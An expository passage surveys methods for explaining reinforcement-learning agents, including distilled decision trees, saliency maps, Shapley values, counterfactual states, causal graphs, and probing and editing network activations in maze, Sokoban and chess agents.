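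A surrogate's agreement with the original policy and its return can diverge widely. In Ms Pac-Man, one surrogate chose the same action as the original 82.9% of the time but earned a low return. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with the original only 54.7% of the time but earned a higher return than the original did. Trees generally earned the best returns of the three surrogate types, and linear equations the worst. The equations were at a disadvantage because they output a number and round it down to get an action, so an output of 6.37 means action 6. The numbering of the actions is arbitrary, so actions 6 and 7 may have nothing in common.

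*ReShap* reports that recordings of one type of agent on these two games contained only one distinct action. A surrogate that always output that action would agree with the recordings perfectly without showing what the agent responds to. An agreement score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a surrogate that always picks the most common action.

Agreement is also a poor measure for continuous actions, such as the force applied to a motor, because two forces are almost never exactly equal. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average squared difference between the two policies' actions. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it needs many tests to follow a diagonal boundary. ORCAID's tests combine inputs, for example by comparing a weighted sum of position and speed with a threshold. Each leaf contains a formula for the action rather than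 a fixed action. The program merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula, and repeats the process with new data, as DAgger does.

On Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, two rules matched the original's return. Each covers one region of positions and speeds:

- acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4
- acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

where x is position and v is speed, both rescaled. Including the conditions that separate the two regions, the model has a size of 16 by the researchers' count. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's models usually had lower error than ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods, and were usually smaller when returns were similar. The largest task had 17 inputs and 6 outputs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that a lower error did not always bring a higher return, since small deviations can accumulate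 and send the two policies down different paths.

### Does the copy explain the original?

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that the original policy works the same way as a readable surrogate, even when the two earn the same return.

First, two policies can earn the same return while acting differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a neural network balances a pole by applying smoothly varying forces and holds it almost upright. The tree distilled from it also keeps the pole up, but it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, so the pole swings back and forth between two limits. An engineer who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the network also jerks the cart from side to side.

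Li and colleagues measured such differences in Pong by comparing how often each policy visits each state, with a distance of zero meaning that the policies visit the same states equally often. Trees from VIPER and from their own method earned similar returns, but VIPER's distance from the original was 0.3445 and theirs was 0.0871. They also found that a version of VIPER trained only on recordings of the original was as faithful as their own tree, yet scored −7.6 points compared with 21.0. On another task, swinging up a jointed arm, the original averaged −102.0 and one of the smallest cloned trees averaged −84.3. A copy that does better than the original must act differently in some states, so a higher return is a warning sign when the copy is meant to explain the original.

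Second, high average agreement can conceal a rare mistake that decides the outcome. VIPER's 31-node tree for simplified Pong scored the maximum in all 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program called Z3 to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not lose from that position, so someone who used the tree to predict the network's failures would have been wrong there.

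Agreement measured on sampled states has the same limitation. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples. A tree that matched 99% of them would still disagree with the original policy on 200. Whether those disagreements matter depends on which examples they are, which the percentage does not show. Weighting each disagreement by how much reward it is expected to lose would help, but that loss is estimated from the original policy's Q-values, which can be wrong.

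Third, a model may be simple enough for a computer to check but too large for a person to understand. In the formal verification study, each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. A person can follow any one decision through at most 15 or 20 tests, but understanding the whole policy would mean keeping track of thousands of branches and noticing where distant ones interact. Even the 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 endings.

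A smaller tree is usually a worse copy. Saulières describes this trade-off for soft trees, which weigh several branches at once. As these trees get deeper, their performance gets closer to the original's, but they become harder to read. Researchers often measure readability by size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, counts leaves. Size is easy to calculate, but the tests in a small tree may still mean nothing to a reader. One of Qian and Zhao's Ms Pac-Man trees reaches a decision after three tests, the first of which is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Feature 12 is an output of the image network with no known meaning, so a reader cannot tell what the agent is responding to.

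Two copies of the same policy can suggest different reasons for its behaviour. Li and colleagues distilled an agent for a commercial fighting game into two trees, one by plain cloning and one by their own method. The cloned tree had an average return of 187.70 and the other tree 190.78, a small difference given how much returns varied between games. The original agent's average was 194.20. In the cloned tree, the most important inputs for attacks were basic ones, such as the distance to the opponent. In the other tree, the most important inputs tracked the agent's progress through a combination of moves. Li and colleagues consider the second account more reasonable because combinations are the best way to win. But the network may not choose its attacks the way a good player should. Testing which account is right would require changing those inputs to the network itself and seeing whether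 its attacks change.

A surrogate is still useful as evidence because it provides a specific hypothesis about the original, which one can test in the situations where it matters. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested their rules in a related way. They took a rule from one side of a symmetrical task, mirrored it and made it override the original network on the other side. On a double pendulum, this improved the network's return by up to 5.0%. The copy therefore helped to show that the original network handled some situations worse than their mirror images.

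### Using the copy instead of the original

Some researchers avoid the question of fidelity by proposing to use the network only as a teacher and replace it with the tree. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this for teams of agents in *MAVIPER*. They limit each tree to a depth of 6 and judge it by its performance in the environment, because they intend to deploy the trees. If the tree makes the decisions, its tests are the actual conditions for each action, so disagreement with the network is no longer a flaw in the explanation.

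This also makes formal checking more valuable, because a proof about the tree applies to the system in use. After finding the losing position in simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. They ran the check again and proved, in less than five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. Making such a precise repair to a neural network, or proving afterwards that it had worked, would be much harder.

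Such a proof depends on an accurate model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong tree always wins, because they had no equations for how the game behaves. For cart-pole, they used simplified physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also found that a perfect score did not guarantee stability, which in engineering means that a controller returns to its target and settles there. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. They obtained a stable tree by copying a conventional engineering controller instead, which made sense for deployment, but the new tree explained nothing about the network.

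Copying a network may not be the best way to get a readable controller. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, point out that a tree fitted after training can be arbitrarily worse than the original, and can be needlessly large because it reproduces the network's useless quirks. They instead train the agent to build a tree from the start. Before acting, the agent can test whether an input is above or below some value, losing a little reward for each test, and it must choose its action from the results alone. A neural network can learn this task, and its choices can then be converted exactly into a tree.

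Replacing a network with a readable model lowers performance when the task is hard to express in a few rules. VIPER's half-cheetah tree received about 4% less reward than the network, even with 9,757 nodes, which is far too many to read. Replacement also requires inputs that mean something to people, which a game screen does not provide without further processing. Nor does it explain what the network has already done. If a network-controlled car has crashed, installing a readable controller may make later journeys easier to explain, but investigators still have to find out why the network steered as it did.

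## Input tests: changing what the agent observes

Investigators who still have the network that steered the car can run it again on an altered observation. For example, they might remove a parked van from the camera image and see whether the car still swerves. This tests the original policy rather than a copy. The result can mislead if the agent would never meet the altered observation in practice, or if the edit changes more than the investigators intended.

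### Blurring parts of the screen

A saliency map colours an image to show which parts most affect a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen. The method blurs one small patch at a time and measures how much the policy's output changes. A blur mostly removes information, whereas a grey square would also add edges that the network might respond to.

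For a frame I and a position (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The score for that position is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²,

where uₐ is the network's raw output for action a on the original frame, before conversion to a probability, and u′ₐ is the same output on the altered frame. Suppose the outputs for three actions are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.6 and 0.5. The score is ½(1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. Greydanus and colleagues calculated a score for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They drew a second map in the same way for the critic's estimate of the return.

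The score does not show which action became more likely, and it can be high even when behaviour would not change. For example, adding 1 to all three outputs gives a score of 1.5 but leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs because these produced sharper maps.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the maps, however, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle scored highly while it lined up the shot. They concluded that it had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always respond in the same way. However, they blurred only the latest frame, and the network's memory could have held the ball's path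 from earlier frames. A low score for the ball therefore means only that seeing it in the latest frame added little. Playing the agent against a different opponent would test the conclusion more directly.

The method did pass a test with a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. In Ms Pac-Man, the maps of some weak agents highlighted corridors but not ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

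### Turning maps into hypotheses

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about what an agent was focusing on, 40 of which also tried to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

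They recommended that a claim specify which objects the map highlights, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. They then tested three claims of this form by editing the game's state and letting the game draw the new screen. Unlike blurring, this produces an image that the game can generate.

The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers have often said that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the maps highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways to test whether the highlight meant that the agent recognised tunnels. If it did, the highlight should have followed the tunnel. The highlight became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location.

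The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly when they were close to the player. But over 1,000 frames, distance and highlighting were at most weakly related, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed the highlighting.

The maps also highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it to tell where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four edits changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. So the score did affect the agent's play, as the maps suggested. But the strength of the highlight stayed much the same whichever edit they made, and it was only weakly related to how much the reward changed.

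These tests are good evidence against inferring an agent's reasons from a map, though they covered only two games and one learning algorithm. The Breakout test also measured where the highlight went rather than where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels even though the map is not evidence that it does.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of useful exploring. A developer told Wu and colleagues that a saliency map of a StarCraft II agent had highlighted irrelevant background, possibly because of a misleading extra reward. The developer tested this idea by changing the algorithm, which then worked. Wu and colleagues built a tool that removes a whole object from the agent's observation and checks whether the decision changes.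 Removing an object gives a result that is easier to interpret than blurring a patch.

### Shapley values

Removing one object at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. If a car would brake for either a red light or a pedestrian, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this problem by considering every combination of inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

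Let v(C) be the policy's output when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With two features, the share of feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

This is the average of what feature 1 adds when it is revealed first and what it adds when it is revealed second. With n features, the average covers every order in which they could be revealed:

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

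where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out feature i. Shapley proved that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the shares.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a car guided by road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The car follows the arrow if it can see the arrow and otherwise turns at random. At the first junction the sign points right, but both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the second the sign points left, and turning right takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, with no discounting.

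| What the car can see | Probability of turning right at junction 1 | Expected return from junction 1 | Expected return from junction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and distance | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Arrow only | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |

The arrow's share of the decision to turn right at the first junction is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance's share is 0. But the arrow's share of the return there is 0, because the car does equally well whichever way it turns. A feature can therefore determine an agent's action without affecting its return. At the second junction, the arrow's share of the return is 5.

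The framework, called SVERL, calculates these two kinds of share separately. For the return, it hides features in the state under study and lets the agent see everything in all other states. Some earlier researchers instead applied Shapley values to the agent's estimates of its return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that this is misleading. In one of the paper's grids, the best move is always north, and the return is 8 from the two lower cells and 9 from the two upper ones. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a share of −0.5. But hiding the row from the agent would not change its moves or its return.

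Shares of the return can also be negative. In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger, knowing the destination reduced the expected return. When the agent knew the destination but not where the passenger was, it was more likely to drive to the destination first.

All these calculations need a rule for how the agent acts when a feature is hidden. SVERL usually averages the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent visits that match the visible features. The road-sign car sees only two signs, one pointing right with 10 miles on it and one pointing left with 2 miles. Because 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, the car's average probability of turning right is 1 when it sees only that distance. The arrow and the distance then get shares of 0.25 each, although the car never uses the distance.

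The alternative is to fill in hidden features independently of the visible ones, which would correctly give the distance a share of 0. But this means running the policy on signs that never occur, such as an arrow to the right with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. The right choice depends on the question. For the warehouse robot that slows down near people on yellow floor, the first rule would divide the credit between the people and the floor, while filling in features independently could show which one the robot responds to.

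Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and twenty features give about a million. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the policy's output when features are hidden and another to produce the shares directly. They prove that the shares are exact if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Training may not find it in practice, so the approximation needs checking too. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in SVERL with a behaviour measure, so that the shares would explain a recurring habit such as tailgating, but they have not implemented this.

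### Counterfactual states

Someone who asks why a car braked may want to know what would have had to be different for it not to brake. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the actual state but leads the policy to choose another action. In symbols, given a state s and an alternative action a′, the aim is to

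minimise over s′: d(s, s′), with π(s′) = a′,

where d measures how different two states are. In the paper's example from Space Invaders, the method redraws the screen so that the agent shoots.

The answer depends on d. Suppose a car brakes whenever the gap ahead is less than two seconds of travel, and it is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind another car. It would not have braked with a gap of 20 metres, or at a speed of 7.5 metres per second. Which change is smaller depends on how d weights metres against metres per second.

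When the input is an image, the smallest change that alters a network's output is often faint noise that a person can't see. Such a change meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing about the game. Researchers therefore use generative models, networks that learn from many game frames to draw new ones. One of the two research questions in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) is whether the generated frames look as though the game had produced them. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, found few methods of this kind for reinforcement learning. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, came after the 2021 paper and also aims for realistic images.

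A realistic-looking input can still show a situation that could never occur in the game. For example, a generated Pac-Man screen might show a perfectly drawn maze with dots missing from a corridor that Pac-Man could not yet have reached. A model that redraws the whole screen may also move several objects at once, making it unclear which one changed the action. If the policy remembers earlier frames, the new frame must be consistent with them too. Editing the state inside a simulator guarantees a correctly drawn screen, but the edited state may still be unreachable in play.

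### How prey form groups without a reward for it

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why many agents move together, which an explanation of one decision does not show. They used simulated predators and prey. A predator gains 1 point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. Agents also receive small penalties for movement, equal to 0.01 times their acceleration and 0.1 times their turning rate. Each agent observes its own position, velocity and direction, and the relative positions and directions of up to six predators and six prey, nearest first. It controls its turning rate and acceleration.

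The reward has no term for other prey. Yet in an arena without walls, where agents that leave on one side reappear on the other, the prey lined up with or without predators, but moved closer together only when predators were present. In an arena with walls, where agents lost 0.1 points for touching a wall, the prey swam in circles.

Mi and colleagues first used Shapley values to rank the observations by their effect on the prey's actions. The nearest predator's position had the largest effect on turning, while acceleration hardly depended on any of the observations. The ranking was not entirely reliable, because the horizontal and vertical parts of a position received different values even though the arena is the same in every direction. The researchers attribute this difference partly to uneven data.

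They then retrained the prey with some observations removed, and tested the results on 20 random seeds. Without the directions of their neighbours, the prey still lined up and formed groups. Without relative positions, they did not coordinate at all. This shows which observations the prey need to learn the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the original policy, because retrained prey may reach the same result in another way. The researchers also tested the original policy with its acceleration fixed at the maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, so varying their acceleration is not what brings them together.

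To find out how turning could produce groups, Mi and colleagues introduced a virtual prey that the real agents could not see, so moving it did not change the rest of the scene. At a given moment, they placed it at each point in the arena, worked out what it would observe there, and fed this to the policy. They coloured each point by the turning rate the policy chose, and called the result an agent response map.

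The maps showed sharp lines, with prey turning in different directions on either side. These lines matched the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the arena into regions according to which predator is nearest.

To see why prey might gather there, suppose two predators are at positions 0 and 10 on a line. A prey at position x between them is min(x, 10 − x) from the nearer one, and this distance is greatest at x = 5, on the boundary. Prey at 4 or 6 therefore get further from the nearer predator by moving towards 5. If every prey flees the nearest predator, they all end up near 5 and form a group, although none is trying to join the others.

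Mi and colleagues tested the map in two ways. They first measured how abruptly the turning rate changed between neighbouring points. The rate of change peaked at about 40 near the boundaries and stayed below 5 elsewhere, which confirms that the boundaries are where they appear to be. However, the jumps may be partly due to how the prey receive their observations. The list of predators starts with the nearest, so the first two entries swap places exactly at a boundary, and any policy that gives most weight to the first entry could show a jump there.

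Following real prey was a better test. With the predators held still, the prey settled about 0.05 units from the boundary. The predators then moved for 50 time units, which shifted the boundary, and the prey returned to it within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. The prey returned at four ratios of predator speed to prey speed, though they strayed further and recovered more slowly when the predators were twice as fast. In another test, the researchers gave the prey a sudden push. The trained prey stayed within 0.15 units of the boundary and soon returned, while groups following three standard rule-based models of animal movement strayed further.

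This is good evidence that the map predicts where prey go. Staying near the boundary is not unique to the trained policy, since the rule-based groups were also fairly close to it before the push, at about 0.10 units. Mi and colleagues also claim that the prey have learned the geometry of the arena and use the boundary as a target. Fleeing the nearest predator would produce the same convergence without any such target, and fits their finding that this predator's position matters most. Hiding the second-nearest predator from the prey could test the two explanations. It would change the prey's behaviour only if they were heading for the boundary, because they could no longer locate it.

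To separate the effect of the walls from that of the predators in the walled arena, the researchers changed each prey's observation so that the nearest predator always appeared at the prey's own position, which gave it no direction to flee in. The prey swam in a stable circle without hitting the walls, and the critic's estimates were lower closer to the walls. But the simulation also fills unused places in the list with zeros, so the altered observation may give the network much the same input as having no predator nearby, a case in which prey already swam in circles.

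The researchers also mapped the critic's estimates in a cooperative task in which robots spread out to fill a star or a letter B. The highest estimates were in the empty centre at first and moved to the edge as the centre filled. This is less surprising than the prey's behaviour, because the reward required robots to be inside the shape and to explore its empty parts. The critic's estimates can also differ from the robots' actions, as they did in CoinRun.

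### Causal graphs from recorded play

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also ask what would happen if something were different, but they put the question to a statistical model of recorded games. Their method produces a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first is estimated to change the second. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent and convert each recorded moment into a list of readable variables. In the strategy game MicroRTS, these are the numbers of each type of unit and building on each side.
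2. For each pair of variables, fit a model that predicts how the second will change next, given the first and all the others.
3. Set the first variable to a high value and then to an average one in this model, keep the rest the same, and take the difference between the predictions.
4. Draw an arrow if at least 97.5% of the model's estimates of this difference have the same sign.

Suppose the model predicts that the enemy will lose 0.2 heavy units when the agent has an average number of ranged units, and 0.5 when it has more. The estimated effect on the enemy's heavy units is −0.3, and the graph may show an arrow from the agent's ranged units to them. This is a causal effect only if the list of variables includes everything that influences both. For example, many numbers rise together as a game goes on, so Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time to the list.

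They tested the method by predicting the agent's action from the variables with arrows into it. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a linear model and a decision tree that used all the state variables.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
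| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a small strategy game) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test included only moments at which the graph had an arrow into the action, so it does not show how well the method works at other moments. Accurate prediction also does not prove that the arrows are causal, since a variable can predict an action without influencing it. Changing a variable in the game is a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues simulated such a change for one MicroRTS position, where the graph implied that building more heavy units would reduce the number of enemy heavy units. One of the new units destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

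Some arrows also depend on how strict the threshold is. Three arrows disappeared from a MicroRTS graph when the central 99% of the estimates, rather than the central 95%, had to exclude zero. Two of them linked the agent's own heavy and ranged units, a relationship that Zhang and colleagues had interpreted as a trade-off in what the agent builds. Other arrows are probably stable but reveal little about the policy. An arrow from barracks to light units would appear for almost any agent, because only barracks can produce light units under the game's rules.

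Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a surrogate for the policy's behaviour, not an account of how the network computes its actions. The graph also depends on experts, who choose its variables before the method looks for arrows between them. To make this choice less arbitrary, the researchers propose that several experts suggest variables independently, debate them using recorded games and then vote. Even so, a graph of unit counts could not show that an agent attacks whenever the enemy leaves its base unguarded, because the counts do not include the units' positions.

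## Network measurements: reading and editing a policy's internal activity

A causal graph built from unit counts does not show how the network itself arrives at an action. As the network processes an observation, each of its neurons outputs a number, called an activation, and later neurons combine these numbers into an action. Researchers with access to the network can record the activations, or overwrite some of them partway through and let the network finish the calculation.

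### Probes and interventions

Take the warehouse robot that slows down near people, who normally work only where the floor is yellow. To find out whether its network registers people, a researcher records activations over many runs, labels each moment by whether somebody was nearby, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the label. A linear probe scores each possible answer k as

l_k = w_k · g,

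where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights for that answer. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

If the probe does well on new runs, the activations contain information that correlates with the presence of people, but the network may not use it. A robot that slows down only for yellow floor may still carry enough of the camera image through its network for a probe to find the people. The probe could also be detecting the floor colour, unless the recordings include people on grey floor. Or it could be computing the answer itself from raw detail. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on the raw observation or on an untrained network, and check that it does much worse.

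To test whether the network uses the information, researchers edit its activations. They might add the weights for "person nearby" to the activations while the robot crosses an empty grey floor, and see whether it slows down. They also try random edits of about the same size, because any large disturbance could change the network's behaviour. Like an edited screen, edited activations may take values that never occur in normal use, which can make the network's response hard to interpret.

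The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, gives an example of how reading activations can mislead. A language model answered "green" when asked the colour of grass, and two features that seemed to be about green were active. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have extracted as a likely unit of meaning. Suppressing one of the two changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other made no difference. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer for the code of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

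The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one feeds into. Ordinary cases may be easier because these features were chosen to look alike, but even the best rankings, which scored 0.355, are a poor substitute for making the edit.

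### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind, on one of the maze-running mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This mouse sometimes ran to the top right-hand corner instead of to the cheese. Its policy is an image-processing network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

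They first studied the mouse's behaviour in 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps. The mouse therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

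About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through the grids, without training a probe, and picked out 11 whose high values appeared where the cheese was. They then replaced these with copies recorded in another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The grids therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the cheese's position, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

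The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one grid to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the n moves leading directly to a target square and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, those values correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of reaching the target without a single wrong turn.

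Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not find those parts, or the mechanism behind the mouse's preference for the corner, which is the behaviour that most needs explaining. This preference still interfered with their edits, since squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to target.

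### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A log of a solved puzzle looks the same whether the agent planned its moves or relied on many learned habits. The difference matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent that plans may solve an unfamiliar layout where learned habits fail.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent with no world model, meaning no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could have another cause. Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting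 their consequences, and acts on the result.

The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board and updates them three times before each move. After training the agent for 250 million steps, the researchers tested whether it tracked two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The possible values for each fact were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers took the correct values from what the agent went on to do.

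Each probe took only one square's 32 activations as input and predicted one of five values, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. They weighted the five values equally when scoring, because a probe could otherwise score well by always predicting "never". The probes far outperformed others that were given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations to the input barely helped, which indicates that the network stores its predictions about a square in that square's activations.

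The predictions, drawn on the board, form paths of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. In some examples the paths grew forwards from a box, in others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In other examples the agent began with a direct route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows better predicted what it later did. The agent also formed plans on boards unlike those in training, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

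To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's "never" weights to the activations. At the square where the long route begins, they added the probe's weights for a direction instead. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

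| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because most of the random edits diverted the agent about 30% of the time. Their success also varied widely between sets of random weights, so the evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer. Each kind of test used 200 levels, but these were 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

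An agent without a plan might also take the long route, just by avoiding squares marked "never". But Bush and colleagues show examples in which the arrows shifted to the long route after the edit, although they had directly edited only the first square of that route. Together with the arrows' improvement over time, this is strong evidence that the agent plans. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but how widely planning occurs is unknown.

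The researchers also examined copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra puzzles it solved when given time to wait. This shows when planning appeared but does not explain why training produced it.

### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had earlier asked a similar question about Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They studied Leela's network without the search program it normally uses to try out lines of play. The network takes in one position and gives each legal move a probability. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Leela's developers had trained this version to imitate the search results of an earlier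 model, so it learned from reinforcement only indirectly.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. They wanted to know whether Leela already represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's move.

A probe predicts where the third move will land by comparing the activations at the first move's destination with those at every other square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

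The researchers altered one detail of each chess position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then used activation patching, running Leela on the original position while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, patching the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

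They also traced how the information travels through the network's 360 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In 60% of longer puzzles, blocking what the heads for the relevant piece carried out of the third move's destination had at least as large an effect.

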